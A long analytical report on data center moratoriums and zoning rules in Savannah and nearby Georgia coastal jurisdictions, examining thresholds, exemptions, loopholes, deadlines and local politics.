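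Some of the stated reasons are exaggerated. The preamble says that large-scale data centers often need millions of gallons of water a day, and it counts any data center of 10 MW or more as large-scale. A huge campus with evaporative cooling could plausibly use that much, but a closed-loop system needs far less. A 10 MW building is unlikely to strain the city's water supply on its own, though Savannah has reason to ask each developer which cooling system it would install.

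The city also asserts in the preamble that infrastructure assessments, utility reports and professional planning analysis support the moratorium. The only attachment to the agenda items was the ordinance, and the city's infrastructure capacity is the first subject staff were supposed to study after the vote. The city may have had preliminary assessments that it didn't publish with the agenda. If so, releasing them would have let residents judge the claim at the hearing.

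Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a conservation group on the Georgia coast, supported acting early but thought a moratorium would be worthwhile only if strong rules followed. Governments must use the time "to craft strong, community-centered laws," he told Van Brimmer. He added that data center companies should accept a community's rules "even if that means staying out."

Beauvais and the city may want different outcomes. In their summary for the council, staff wrote that the purpose of the study was to find the zoning and development standards "necessary to accommodate large-scale data center development" while protecting public health and safety. That wording suggests they expected to allow large data centers somewhere in Savannah, under conditions. Johnson left the question more open, asking whether the benefits were worth the effects at all.

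National politicians took up the issue within days, though neither was responding to Savannah in particular. US Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium on 28 August, the day after the vote. On 31 August President Trump wrote on Truth Social that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor." He promised jobs and much lower taxes to places that accept them. Effingham officials make a similar case with figures, and Savannah's study is also supposed to examine jobs and tax revenue. Because the moratorium has an end date, the city can still decide that Trump is right about the economic benefits.

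### The study and the rules to follow

The ordinance requires the city to carry out the study while the moratorium is in force. Staff must assess whether the water, sewer, stormwater, power and road systems could support large data centers, and how the centers would affect employment, tax revenue, property values and quality of life. They must also consider whether data centers need their own zoning category, an overlay district (an extra layer of rules on top of the existing zoning) or special use review, which was Johnson's original idea. Finally, they must propose standards for setbacks, screening, noise, lighting and water, separate standards for converted warehouses, and any changes needed to the comprehensive plan, the city's long-term guide to growth.

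That is a lot to finish in five months, especially since new zoning rules usually go through both the planning commission and the council. For the two ordinary amendments considered in August, Lidy's department proposed the changes, the planning commission made its recommendations, and the council held a hearing and a first reading on 13 August before listing them for a second reading two weeks later. If Savannah follows the same steps for data centers, a draft would probably have to reach the planning commission by early January 2027 for the council to adopt it before the moratorium expires late that month.

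One of those August amendments would also move intake of development applications from the city to the planning commission. If it takes effect, the commission's staff could become the first to handle a data center application. Some council members, however, want to reduce the commission's role.

It is unclear how much of the study the city had completed by early December 2026, or whether the council would seek more time. Staff raised the possibility of an extension from the beginning. The ordinance allows a single extension of up to 60 days, and only if the council finds that the study is unfinished and a pause is still necessary. Otherwise the moratorium ends automatically, even if the council hasn't adopted new rules. A developer could then apply to build at the paper mill or convert an empty warehouse under the code that worried the city in August. Savannah could avoid a gap like Coweta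 County's by scheduling its vote on an extension well before the deadline.

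## What Savannah's ordinance prohibits and allows

Savannah's ordinance prohibits data centers of 10 MW or more. It also prohibits converting existing warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers of any size. City staff must turn away a project that falls under either prohibition.

Some press summaries merge the two prohibitions. Van Brimmer described the target as projects with at least 10 MW of power and at least 200,000 square feet of industrial space, which could wrongly suggest that a 50 MW campus on open land is allowed. Direct Message News applied the floor-area limit to new construction as well as conversions, but a new building can be any size if its data center stays below 10 MW. The Current GA (2026), which carried GPB's story on the vote, kept the prohibitions separate.

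The text that the City of Savannah published with its agenda has blanks for the date and the mayor's signature, and the council could have amended it before voting. The council seems unlikely to have changed the main terms, since GPB's report after the vote gave the same thresholds and 155-day period, but smaller provisions could differ in the signed version.

### What staff may not process

During the moratorium, no city department, official, employee or agent may accept, process or approve an application for a prohibited project. The ban covers every stage of approval, including rezonings, special use permits, variances, site plans, land disturbance permits and building permits. For conversions, it also covers change of occupancy permits, which an owner might otherwise use to repurpose a finished building. It applies in every zoning district.

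The word "agent" may matter if the council moves application intake to the Metropolitan Planning Commission. The commission's staff don't work only for the city, but they would presumably act as its agents when handling a Savannah application.

During the moratorium, a developer can still buy land, hire engineers and negotiate with Georgia Power, because none of that requires an application to the city. OpenAI held private talks about power, land and taxes in Effingham County for about nine months before it announced anything. A developer could do the same in Savannah while the moratorium is in effect and apply the day after it ends.

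Owners can also do anything else with their property that the zoning code allows. The city can approve a factory on a site that a data center developer wanted, or the conversion of a large warehouse to another use.

### How the city measures 10 MW

The 10 MW threshold refers to a data center's total designed electrical load. The city's definition of a data center includes cooling, power conditioning and backup equipment, so the total should cover all the power the facility can draw, not just what reaches the servers. A data center advertised as having 7 MW of computing could therefore reach the threshold.

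Because the ordinance uses the word "designed," the city should treat a data center designed for 30 MW as a 30 MW project from the start, even if the developer plans to switch on only 5 MW in the first year.

Staff can take the figure from design documents, engineering specifications, applications for utility service or a combination of these. This is sensible because a developer might give the city a low number and ask the utility for a higher one. However, the ordinance doesn't expressly let staff demand the utility application, and it doesn't specify which document controls if the figures differ.

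A building counts as a data center only if housing computers is its primary purpose. A hospital or an office with its own server room is outside the definition, however much power it uses.

### When separate projects count as one

A 10 MW threshold would be easy to avoid if a developer could build three 9 MW data centers side by side. The ordinance therefore requires the city to add the capacities of two or more data centers together if any of the following is true:

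- Their parcels are within 1,000 feet of each other.
- They share infrastructure, such as a substation, a cooling system, fiber optic connections or backup generators.
- They are under common ownership or control.

The city measures the distance between property lines, so two buildings on large parcels could be half a mile apart and still count together.

The city treats two companies as being under common ownership if one owns at least 25% of the other, or if a parent company owns at least 25% of each. Joint ventures also count, as do companies that the same people manage or operate. An investment fund that owned 25% of each of two rival developers would therefore link their projects, even if the developers had no contact with each other.

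These rules go further than they need to. A utility substation normally serves many customers, so two unrelated data centers in different neighborhoods could share one without their owners knowing. Read literally, the rules would also count a company's two 6 MW data centers at opposite ends of the city as one 12 MW data center. But the definition begins more narrowly, with data centers on a single parcel or on adjoining parcels under common ownership, so a developer could argue that the council never meant to combine sites that are far apart.

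A separate anti-evasion clause makes it a violation to split, phase or otherwise arrange a project to avoid the thresholds. Under the clause, the city treats the pieces as one project. The ordinance sets no fine of its own for the violation.

City Manager Joseph Melder, or someone he designates, decides whether several projects are really one. He must consider ownership, distance, shared infrastructure, total capacity, and whether the developers planned, marketed or financed the projects together. He must put his decision in writing with specific findings, but the ordinance sets no deadline for it. An applicant then has 30 days to appeal to the council, which must hear the appeal within 45 days. An appeal could take up nearly half of the 155-day moratorium.

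The definition requires the city to add projects together if they have any one connection. But the anti-evasion clause has the city manager weigh several factors, which suggests that one connection might not be enough.

### Four invented projects

The city must refuse an application for a new 12 MW data center on an empty site, regardless of the building's size or the land's zoning. The developer could shrink the design to 9 MW and apply again, provided the site isn't connected to another data center that would bring the total to 10 MW or more. The ordinance expressly exempts data centers below 10 MW, so a developer who really builds a smaller one isn't arranging the project to evade the threshold. Building 9 MW now with a plan to add 3 MW later, however, would be a violation.

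The city probably also has to refuse two 6 MW data centers 800 feet apart, even if their owners are unrelated. Because they are within 1,000 feet of each other, the definition treats them as one 12 MW data center. If one were already operating, it could continue, and only the new one would be blocked.

The owners could argue that the anti-evasion factors mostly favor them, since they have no common ownership, shared equipment or joint plan. They could also argue that the exemption covers any data center below 10 MW and each of theirs is only 6 MW. The exemption argument is weaker because it would also exempt two adjoining 6 MW buildings with the same owner, which is what the council was trying to prevent. But even the argument from the factors would be hard for the city manager to accept, because the word "shall" in the definition leaves little room for it.

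There is still a case for the rule, because two neighboring data centers put the same load on a water main or power line whoever owns them. But a landowner can lose the chance to build because of an unrelated neighbor's project. The ordinance also doesn't settle whether a project still at the application stage counts as a data center for this purpose, so it's unclear what happens if the second owner applies a month after the first.

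The ordinance contradicts itself on whether it covers the conversion of a 250,000-square-foot warehouse into a 4 MW data center. It applies to all conversions of large industrial buildings "regardless of Electrical Capacity," but a few lines later it lists things to which it "shall NOT apply," starting with data centers of less than 10 MW.

The better reading is that the city must refuse a conversion even if it is small enough for the exemption. The conversion ban is in the ordinance's title, and it applies regardless of capacity under both the definition of a conversion and the description of what the moratorium covers. If the exemption prevailed, the ban would have no effect, because the 10 MW prohibition already covers larger conversions. The council also had reasons for the ban that don't depend on how much power a data center uses, such as keeping big industrial buildings available for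 other employers.

Another exemption is also stricter for large industrial buildings, as the drafters evidently intended. A data center that was already operating in one can stay there only if it doesn't seek more floor space or electrical capacity. Elsewhere in the city, an existing 5 MW data center can grow to 9 MW.

The warehouse's owner still has a reasonable argument. The wording "This Ordinance shall NOT apply" is very plain, and courts often resolve doubts about a zoning restriction in the landowner's favor. The owner's reading would make some words redundant, but that is only weak evidence against it, because the list of exemptions is already repetitive. It has a separate entry for existing data centers below 10 MW, which the general exemption for small data centers covers anyway.

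The council could fix this by adding "except in a warehouse or large industrial building" to the exemption. The change is worth making because Savannah is most likely to see small conversions, judging by the early inquiries about empty buildings.

The conversion ban's 200,000-square-foot threshold applies to the whole building, and the ban covers converting it "in whole or in part." An owner therefore could not lease 10,000 square feet of a 250,000-square-foot warehouse to a small data center. Connected buildings count as one building. The ban also covers a building that began as a factory or warehouse and later became something else, since either its original purpose or its most recent use is enough to qualify it.

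But the ban covers only the reuse of an existing building, so an owner could apparently demolish the 250,000-square-foot warehouse and build a new 4 MW data center on the same land. Few owners would tear down a sound building for that, but an owner with an obsolete one might. Demolition would not help preserve the city's stock of industrial buildings.

The city can process an application for a 9 MW conversion of a 150,000-square-foot building, because the project is below both thresholds. This result is a little odd beside the 4 MW warehouse conversion, which would use less than half as much power. It makes sense if the aim is to preserve very large industrial buildings. But the city also worries about conversions with weak structures, inadequate fire suppression or noisy cooling equipment near other businesses, and these problems may be just as serious in a 150,000-square-foot building.

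Developers can still apply to build small data centers that the moratorium doesn't cover, but their projects need approval under the existing code, which has the gaps that led the council to act. Staff would have to decide which use already in the code a data center most resembles, according to Direct Message News.

If the same developer wanted 12 MW in the 150,000-square-foot building, the city would very probably refuse, though the ordinance is worded too loosely. It defines a "conversion" as the reuse of a building of at least 200,000 square feet, so this project wouldn't count as one. The city would have to classify it as either a new large data center or an expansion of an existing one, and neither label quite fits a project that puts servers in an old factory.

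### Other exemptions

Existing data centers can continue routine maintenance, repairs and equipment replacement if the work doesn't raise their capacity to 10 MW or more. An operator can therefore replace old servers with newer ones that use more power, within that limit. However, a data center in a large industrial building could lose its exemption if it increases capacity at all.

The ordinance also exempts telecommunications facilities that state law regulates. Because it does not restrict power infrastructure, a utility could build a substation in Savannah during the moratorium, even one meant mainly for a future data center.

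### Applications and projects already under way

A pending application keeps its filing date while it is on hold, so the applicant doesn't have to start again and doesn't lose their place in line. But the ordinance doesn't guarantee that the city will judge the application under the old rules when the hold ends. For that, the applicant needs a vested right.

To claim a vested right to build a new data center, a developer must already have had a valid building permit for a large-scale data center and spent substantial money in reliance on it. For a conversion, a change of occupancy permit also qualifies. Developers in Georgia can sometimes also rely on an official assurance, but the ordinance doesn't mention assurances. A developer with only a letter or a promise from a city official would probably have to go to court.

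The owner or operator of an occupied warehouse can use a binding contract for the conversion, or a binding agreement to end the current tenant's lease, in place of a permit if the owner has also spent substantial sums in reliance on it. The likely reason is fairness, since an owner who has given up a paying tenant to make way for a data center stands to lose a lot.

The owner of an empty warehouse can't use this route, even after signing a contract and spending the same amount of money. This is hard to reconcile with the council's finding elsewhere in the ordinance that the problems with conversions don't depend on whether a building is occupied. The owner may have turned away other tenants while negotiating with a data center company, and would get nothing in return.

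"Substantial" means material in relation to the total cost of the project. Examples include site preparation, foundations, utility installation and materials made specially for the building. Because the test depends on total cost, vested rights are harder to obtain for a bigger project. Spending $5 million on foundations would clearly be material to a $50 million data center, but perhaps not to a $5 billion campus. The examples don't include buying land or paying architects, though the list isn't exhaustive.

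Developers had 30 days to file a written claim with supporting documents. If Mayor Van Johnson signed the ordinance on the day of the vote, the deadline was 26 September 2026. Anyone who missed the deadline gave up the claim, at least under the ordinance. The city manager then had 15 business days to decide each complete claim. This decision cannot be appealed to the council, unlike the city manager's other decisions under the ordinance.

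These provisions may have had little effect. Nobody had formally applied to build a large data center before the vote, so nobody could have had a permit for one. The person most likely to have had a valid claim is an owner with a private contract to convert an occupied warehouse.

### Five conditions for an exception

A developer without a vested right can ask the city manager for an exception. The applicant must prove all of the following by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases:

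- The applicant has made binding commitments, with financial guarantees, to pay for infrastructure improvements that fully offset the project's effects on water, sewer, stormwater, electrical and road systems.
- The project complies with the city's existing noise, environmental and land use rules.
- Refusing the exception would deprive the property of all economically viable use.
- The exception is consistent with public health, safety and welfare.
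- For a conversion, a licensed engineer has certified that the building and site can support a data center without harming neighbors.

The condition on economically viable use is so hard to meet that the others are almost irrelevant. The moratorium forbids one kind of use for a few months. An owner of industrial land can still build a factory or distribution center, lease the land for storage, or keep using an existing warehouse. Even an owner who can't find a tenant would struggle to show that the property has no viable use, because the city didn't cause the slow market. The council also declared in the preamble that owners keep all economically viable uses of their property during the moratorium, so the city manager would have to find this wrong in at least one case to grant an exception.

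The combination of conditions is also strange, because it's hard to think of a realistic project that would meet both. A landowner whose property had lost all its value would have a strong claim to relief, but would still have to guarantee sewer and road improvements before getting any. A rich developer could afford the improvements but would almost certainly fail to show that the property had no viable use.

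By contrast, the condition on existing rules is easy to meet because the city has no noise or water standards written for data centers. The public welfare condition is so broad that it gives the city manager wide discretion, although the list's stated purpose is to provide objective criteria.

The exception is probably there to help the city defend the ordinance in court, and few if any projects are likely to qualify for it. The city manager must issue written findings on every condition but has no deadline. A rejected applicant can appeal to the council on the same timetable as in a dispute over combined projects, and the council must apply the same five conditions. Waiting for the moratorium to end would be quicker for most developers.

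### The required study

The ordinance lists six subjects for the city's study, from infrastructure capacity to standards for conversions. The list covers most of the questions that Johnson raised at the council meeting, as reported by The Current GA. It only partly covers his question about the electrical grid, because the study includes electrical distribution (the local network) but not whether Georgia Power will have enough generation or what that will cost its customers.

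The list omits two of the reasons the council gave for the moratorium in the preamble: exhaust from backup diesel generators, including nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and the waste heat that data centers release into surrounding neighborhoods. It includes fire suppression only under conversions, even though Effingham residents worried about battery fires at a data center that OpenAI will build from scratch. Staff should add these topics, which they can do because the list is a minimum. If the study leaves out generator exhaust, the new code may well leave it out too.

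### How long the moratorium lasts

The moratorium lasts 155 days from the day the mayor signed the ordinance. If he signed it on 27 August 2026, the moratorium expires on 29 January 2027, or a day earlier if the day of signing counts as the first day. A later signature would delay the expiration.

The ordinance allows one 60-day extension, which would take the moratorium to 30 March 2027, for a maximum of 215 days. An extension requires a new ordinance, with public notice and a hearing under the state's Zoning Procedures Law, so the council would need to start the process well before the end of January.

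The council might be unable to make the required finding that the study is incomplete while the moratorium is still useful. Suppose staff finish the study in mid-January, but the planning commission and the council need until March to turn it into zoning rules. Without the moratorium, developers could apply under the old code during that time, but the council couldn't truthfully find that the study was incomplete. Staff would therefore have a reason to finish the study later. Requiring a finding that the new rules were not yet in force would have avoided the problem.

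The council could still amend the ordinance or adopt a new moratorium, since the 215-day cap applies only to this one. But a new moratorium would undercut the cap's main value, which is to assure landowners that the restriction will be short. Savannah's cap is about seven months, less than half the length DeKalb County's moratorium has reached through extensions.

The city gave no reason for the 155-day length in the ordinance or in its staff summary for the vote. That is about five months, which may have been the staff's estimate of how long the study would take. With the full extension, the moratorium would last longer than the 180-day minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends.

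If a court blocks enforcement of all or part of the ordinance, the countdown to the moratorium's expiration pauses until the court's order ends, and the city clerk must keep a public record of the new expiration date. For example, if a judge suspended the ban on warehouse conversions for two months, the ban on 10 MW data centers would also last two months longer, even though it had stayed in force the whole time.

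It is unclear how this works with the ordinance's cap, which provides that "in no event" may the moratorium last more than 215 days from its effective date. If a court blocked the whole ordinance for 90 days, starting in December 2026, adding those days back would extend the original 155 days to 29 April 2027, which is 245 days after the vote. The city could argue that the cap counts only the days when the moratorium was in force. A developer would answer that the cap runs from a fixed date and has no exception for lawsuits, and on the wording alone the developer has the better case.

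## The rest of Chatham County: Garden City, Bloomingdale, Port Wentworth and the unincorporated area

Savannah's moratorium applies only within the city limits. Port Wentworth, Garden City, Bloomingdale and the Chatham County commission have made their own decisions about data centers. Port Wentworth acted first, eight months before Savannah. It wrote permanent rules allowing data centers while its residents were asking for a moratorium.

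### How Port Wentworth came to allow data centers

Port Wentworth has about 15,000 people and lies between Savannah and the Effingham County line. Industrial zoning covers about 28% of the city. At the start of its 20 November 2025 meeting, the council added a zoning amendment on data centers to the agenda. City Attorney Scott Robichaux said the idea came from talks with "partners interested in bringing data centers to some of our industrial property," according to the City of Port Wentworth's *11 20 2025 Regular City Council Minutes* (2025). He told the council that data centers would bring far less truck traffic than typical industrial uses. In December he said the city had no signed agreement for a data center.

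The draft ordinance, which the city included in the City of Port Wentworth's *12 18 2025 Regular City Council Agenda Packet* (2025), made data centers a permitted use in the I-1 industrial district and kept them out of the three commercial districts. It set no minimum or maximum size. A developer would have to meet several conditions before the city accepted even a concept plan:

- The developer must show, through an official notice or an approved agreement, that the project can get the water and electricity it needs.
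- The plan must include engineering designs for the cooling system.
- Every project needs the paperwork for a Development of Regional Impact review, even if the state doesn't require one.
- Data center buildings must stand at least 500 feet from residentially zoned land, or 300 feet if a major road runs between them.

The condition on regional review is good because it would give the city information about projects too small for the state's process. Effingham County left much of that information off its form for OpenAI's campus.

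The draft measured the setback from the buildings that house computers and didn't mention outdoor cooling units or generators, which make much of the noise. A developer could apparently put that equipment between the building and the nearest homes. The draft also had no decibel limit, whereas Bartow County's ordinance limits noise directly.

Robichaux repeatedly told the planning commission on 15 December that the amendment "is not an approval of data centers." The amendment did not approve any particular project, but once the code lists a use as permitted, the council has much less freedom to reject a project of that kind. The council still votes on concept plans, as it did in July 2026 for a small downtown development of shops and apartments.

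About 30 residents came to the planning commission's meeting. Roughly half spoke, all against data centers, The Current GA (2025) reported. They worried about water, electricity, noise and an AI bubble, and one asked for an outright ban. Commissioner Patrick Donovan, a real estate agent, worried about home values and wanted a more detailed ordinance. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, the coastal conservation group that later supported Savannah's moratorium, pointed out that the full text had been public only since the previous Friday. The commissioners voted 7-0 to reject the amendment. An eighth recused himself because he had done consulting work for two municipalities considering data centers.

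### The limit on groundwater

Port Wentworth already uses about 200,000 of the 232,000 gallons a day its permit allows it to pump from the Floridan aquifer, which lies under the coast. The city is in what the state calls a "red zone," where regulators have cut groundwater use to protect the aquifer. City Manager Steve Davis said the city can't drill new wells.

That leaves about 32,000 gallons a day, which would be enough for some closed-loop data centers but not for a large center with evaporative cooling. Debbie Wiley, a resident, told the commission that a large center uses hundreds of thousands to more than a million gallons a day.

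Davis answered that a data center in Port Wentworth wouldn't use any groundwater. The city also buys treated surface water, which comes from rivers or lakes, from Savannah, and he said Port Wentworth could supply 200,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater for cooling. The wastewater is the more convincing option because using it takes nothing from the drinking supply. Resident LaRay Benton objected that a data center using the surface water would take up capacity the city needs for shops, hotels and homes.

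Buying more surface water would also depend on Savannah, which is supposed to be studying its water capacity during its moratorium. Savannah does not control zoning in Port Wentworth but could supply water to a data center there.

The draft's requirement for proof of water supply would address part of this problem by preventing a developer from winning approval before securing water. It would not limit how much water the developer could use, so a project with a large enough supply agreement could still install evaporative cooling.

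### The council's vote

On 18 December, three days after the planning commission's rejection, the council approved a revised version, Ordinance 25-12-01. The vote was apparently 4–1. The City of Port Wentworth's *12 18 2025 Regular City Council Minutes* (2026) run the yes and no columns together, but Councilwoman ArtLise Alston-Cone had argued against the ordinance and almost certainly cast the no vote. Mayor Pro Tem Gabrielle Nelson recused herself.

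Alston-Cone said she wasn't opposed to data centers. She wanted the ordinance to distinguish between types and sizes, limit their use of resources and specify where each size could go. She moved to postpone the vote until February or March 2026, but nobody seconded the motion. The city had no signed deal, and two or three more months would have let it borrow from the ordinances Beauvais had recommended to the planning commission.

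The supporters talked mostly about taxes and traffic. Mayor Gary Norton, at his last regular voting meeting, said tax revenue from a data center could help keep residents' taxes and utility rates down. Davis said data center traffic would be mainly employees' cars and occasional deliveries. He also said that Georgia Power had enough capacity in the region and that each data center would need its own substation, which would make the grid more resilient.

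Councilman Mark Stephens, who has worked in and around data centers, said there was no evidence that they lower property values. He cited Alpharetta, an Atlanta suburb where values have risen sharply despite several data centers. That example doesn't show much, because prices in a growing suburb could rise even if data centers were limiting the increase for some houses. Comparing houses near a data center with similar houses farther away would be more useful.

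The revised ordinance was stricter than the draft in at least one way. Davis said it would limit generators to emergencies and a monthly daytime test of 15 to 30 minutes. He also said it would require a 500-foot setback from residential zones, compared with the 75 to 100 feet the city had required for industrial land.

At the same meeting, the council rezoned about 97 acres off Highway 30 from residential to I-1. The applicants wanted to build an outdoor storage yard with a rail spur. Under the new rules, I-1 zoning would also let a later owner propose a data center there, though rail lines and wetlands make the site hard to reach.

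### Calls for a moratorium in Port Wentworth

Mayor-elect Tracy Saunders had praised the planning commission for listening to residents when it rejected the draft. She took office in January 2026, but all six council members stayed on, including the four who had voted for the ordinance. The mayor doesn't appear in the council's recorded votes, so her election didn't change the balance of votes.

Residents kept raising data centers at city council meetings. On 21 May a speaker, apparently planning commissioner Patrick Donovan, brought up a petition for a temporary moratorium, according to the City of Port Wentworth's *05 21 2026 Regular City Council Minutes* (2026). Beauvais and another person also spoke about data centers that night. Donovan raised the subject again in June, and a resident brought up concerns about it in July. The council did not vote on a data center moratorium at any of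 the three meetings.

Port Wentworth did use moratoriums for other things. In June the council extended a halt on rezoning land for housing by another six months to make sure infrastructure and wastewater capacity could keep up with growth, according to the City of Port Wentworth's *06.18.2026 Regular City Council Minutes* (2026). In July it extended a moratorium on detention centers to 31 October so that staff could finish updating the rules, according to the city's *07.16.2026 Regular City Council Minutes* (2026). The city also had a moratorium on mobile homes.

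Port Wentworth already has rules for data centers, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. But a council can also pause applications while it improves existing rules, and the planning commission had told Port Wentworth's council that its rules needed more work.

OpenAI announced its Effingham campus six days after the July meeting. It is unclear whether the council has reconsidered since then. Van Brimmer's late-August article on moratoriums along the coast doesn't mention one in Port Wentworth, though it isn't presented as a complete list.

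### Garden City's six-month moratorium

Garden City has almost 11,000 people and is the county's fourth-largest city, after Savannah, Pooler and Port Wentworth. On 15 June 2026 the mayor and the four council members present voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium, The Current GA reported. The vote came five weeks before the OpenAI announcement, so the city wasn't reacting to that project. Few people attended. Beauvais, the only member of the public to comment, praised the council and warned that more developers were looking at the coast.

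The council noted in the resolution that the city's zoning ordinance didn't define data centers or adequately address their effects. It cited their demand for electricity and water, the noise of cooling equipment and generators, and how few jobs they create for the space they occupy. City Manager Rhonda Ferrell thought six months would be enough because the city had already begun its research.

Garden City's moratorium covers the "establishment, construction, or expansion of Data Centers within any zoning district" and has no size threshold. Savannah can still process an application for a new 5 MW data center, but Garden City must refuse the same project. Garden City must also refuse expansions of existing data centers, which Savannah allows within limits.

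A blanket rule is easier to apply than Savannah's because staff don't need to work out a project's electrical load or decide whether two neighboring buildings count as one. But the city also turns away small projects that might cause no trouble. That seems acceptable for six months, but it would be hard to justify permanently with the reasons the council gave, since a small server building doesn't place a heavy demand on the power grid.

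Garden City also stopped accepting data center applications for business licenses, zoning permits, building permits, conditional use permits and variances. The business licenses matter because a company might be able to install servers in a finished building with little or no construction. If it called the space a warehouse or an office, it might not need zoning approval either, but it would still need a license. Savannah's halt on change of occupancy permits for conversions guards against a similar problem.

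The list omits rezonings, which Savannah's includes. A landowner in Garden City could perhaps ask the council to rezone a site during the moratorium and apply for the other permits afterwards. This gap is probably minor because the council could refuse.

Counted from the vote, the six-month moratorium ends on 15 December 2026. In early December it was unclear whether the council had extended it or adopted permanent rules. If the council does neither, developers will be able to apply under a zoning ordinance that still doesn't define data centers. If it hadn't started on new rules by early December, it would have had trouble giving notice and holding a hearing in time.

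### Bloomingdale

Little information is available about Bloomingdale's moratorium. On 25 August 2026, Van Brimmer named the city among several "industrial-heavy jurisdictions" near Savannah that had temporarily banned data centers in recent months. He didn't say when its council voted, how the members split, how long the ban would last, or whether it covers every data center, as Garden City's does, or only large ones. If Bloomingdale acted in early summer and chose a period like Garden City's, its ban could expire around the end of 2026.

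### Chatham County's 155 days

The county commission apparently adopted its own moratorium on 11 September 2026, two weeks after Savannah. The main account, Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026), is a weak source. It describes the moratorium as approved in some passages and as a draft or a proposed twelve-month pause in others, probably because an editor updated an older article without changing all of it. It gives no vote count.

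The moratorium is probably real, because the article gives a specific date and cites a story The Current GA published the same day. The details are less certain, so anyone planning to build in the county should check them against the signed ordinance.

According to the article, the moratorium lasts 155 days and covers data centers of at least 10 MW in the unincorporated area. Both numbers match Savannah's. The moratorium also restricts converting warehouses and industrial buildings, but the article doesn't mention whether the county copied Savannah's 200,000-square-foot threshold. Without a size threshold, the county's rule would cover many more buildings.

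In late August, Commissioner Dean Kicklighter of the 7th District had proposed a twelve-month moratorium. He has said the commissioners could extend the shorter period if they still lack information when it ends, although the ordinance limits the extension. County officials want to know more about electricity, water, land use and nearby development before they set permanent standards. If the 155 days began on the day of the vote, they end on 13 February 2027.

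A practical advantage of matching Savannah's terms is that the staff of the Metropolitan Planning Commission, which serves both governments, could draft one set of standards for both to adopt. If the two governments' rules differed, a developer could choose the weaker set by moving a project a short distance.

The 10 MW threshold may be hard to enforce. Commissioners in Durham County, North Carolina, voted 4–1 on 24 August for a nine-month moratorium that exempted some smaller data centers. One commissioner, Larissa Williamson, said the county would have difficulty checking whether a data center stayed within a limit on electricity use, because the county doesn't control the supply. Nida Allam, who opposed the exemption, cast the only vote against. Chatham could have the same difficulty if a developer builds a 9 MW data center and later draws more power. The county can ask for design documents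 before construction, but it would probably need the utility's help to learn how much power a finished building uses.

### Where a county moratorium doesn't apply

Chatham County's moratorium doesn't apply inside Savannah, Port Wentworth, Garden City, Bloomingdale or Pooler, so it would have little effect on a developer who could find a suitable site in a city still accepting applications.

In October 2026, a developer planning a 30 MW data center would have had to avoid Savannah, Garden City and the unincorporated area, and probably Bloomingdale. The developer could have applied to build on industrial land in Port Wentworth, unless the council had changed its position since July. Pooler, the county's second-largest city, may also have been an option, as there are no reports that it has adopted a moratorium or data center rules.

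The people most affected by a data center might have no vote in the city that made the decision about it. Noise from a site near Port Wentworth's edge could reach homes in the unincorporated area, where residents elect the county commission but not the city council. They could still speak at a hearing.

Annexation could widen the gap, because the owner of unincorporated land beside Port Wentworth could ask the city to annex it and zone it for industry. If the council agreed, the county's moratorium would no longer apply to the site. The City of Forsyth's annexation had the same effect on a data center project in Monroe County. The council would have to vote on the annexation and the zoning, so residents would have a chance to object first.

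The moratoriums also end at different times, from mid-December in Garden City to mid-February in the unincorporated area. If one government lets its moratorium lapse without new rules, developers can apply there while neighboring moratoriums are still in effect.

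## The southern coast: Camden County, Kingsland, Glynn County and Jesup

Camden County adopted a data center moratorium on 5 May 2026, eleven weeks before OpenAI announced its Effingham campus. It was the first county on the Georgia coast to do so, according to The Current's *The Tide*. A Florida businessman had asked Kingsland, a city in Camden, to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. Glynn County, just to the north, had received no data center proposals. In April it adopted zoning that allows data centers.

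### Kingsland's March ordinance

Kingsland's mayor and council wrote rules for data centers before the rezoning request became public. They adopted Ordinance 2026-03 on 9 March, sorting data centers by size from "minor" facilities to "major" data centers and "data center campuses." The main provisions, as listed in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), were:

- Major data centers could go only in light or heavy industrial zones, and each needed a special land use permit.
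- They had to be 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, with a 100-foot buffer beside non-industrial areas.
- Developers had to use closed-loop cooling and document their water use.
- The city set noise limits for day and night and restricted generator testing.
- Developers had to submit plans for power and substations, water and sewer service, stormwater, and the phases of construction.

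These rules were stricter than Port Wentworth's in some important ways. Port Wentworth set similar distances from homes, but it made data centers a permitted use in its industrial district, and its draft had no decibel limit.

Critics said the way the council adopted the ordinance might have violated state public meeting laws, The Current reported. In a public notice in early May, the city said "more work needs to be done before the ordinance moves forward." Staff were checking how the ordinance fit with the rest of the zoning code and whether the city should have taken more steps before the vote. The city manager, Lee Spell, apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight."

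It is unclear which step Kingsland missed. Jones County had to rescind its zoning amendments because the public notice was defective, so the city had good reason to fix the problem before a developer or a resident sued.

### The request to rezone 682 acres

The land lies along Interstate 95 and Laurel Island Parkway, and most of it was once timberland owned by Gilman Paper. Two companies led by Kirk Tovey, a businessman based in Jacksonville, Florida, own the adjoining parcels. Power lines cross the property, but it has little other infrastructure, according to Lee (2026) in *The Tide*.

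About 536 acres were already inside Kingsland, and Tovey wanted the city to rezone them for light industry. The other 146 acres were in unincorporated Camden County. He asked Kingsland to annex them and give them the same zoning.

Jeff Beauvais of the coastal conservation group One Hundred Miles later called this the first "fully fledged application for a data center" on the Georgia coast. That slightly overstates it, because the request was to rezone land for an industrial park, and a major data center there would still have needed a special land use permit under the March ordinance.

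Tovey's plans for the site's power use are also unclear, but the land could have held a very large project. The Coweta County development approved in April has about 900 MW planned on 829 acres, and OpenAI plans 3.2 GW on about 1,400 acres. At those densities, the site's 682 acres would hold roughly 740 to 1,560 MW, if the data centers took up the whole site and a utility could supply that much power.

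Residents had some warning of the request because Lee reported on it on 24 April, ten days before Kingsland's planning and zoning board was due to consider it. The board's agenda named Tovey. Lee argued that posting agendas early gives people time to contact their representatives and can help show who is behind a company that owns land. Effingham's residents had no such warning about OpenAI's project.

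### The Kings Bay commander's letter

On Friday 1 May, Capt. William Dull, commander of Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay, asked Kingsland's mayor to postpone the requests. The base is the only East Coast homeport for the Atlantic Fleet's ballistic missile submarines, according to a fact sheet from the US military's Readiness and Environmental Protection Integration (REPI) program. The base covers 16,000 acres near Kingsland, a quarter of them protected wetlands.

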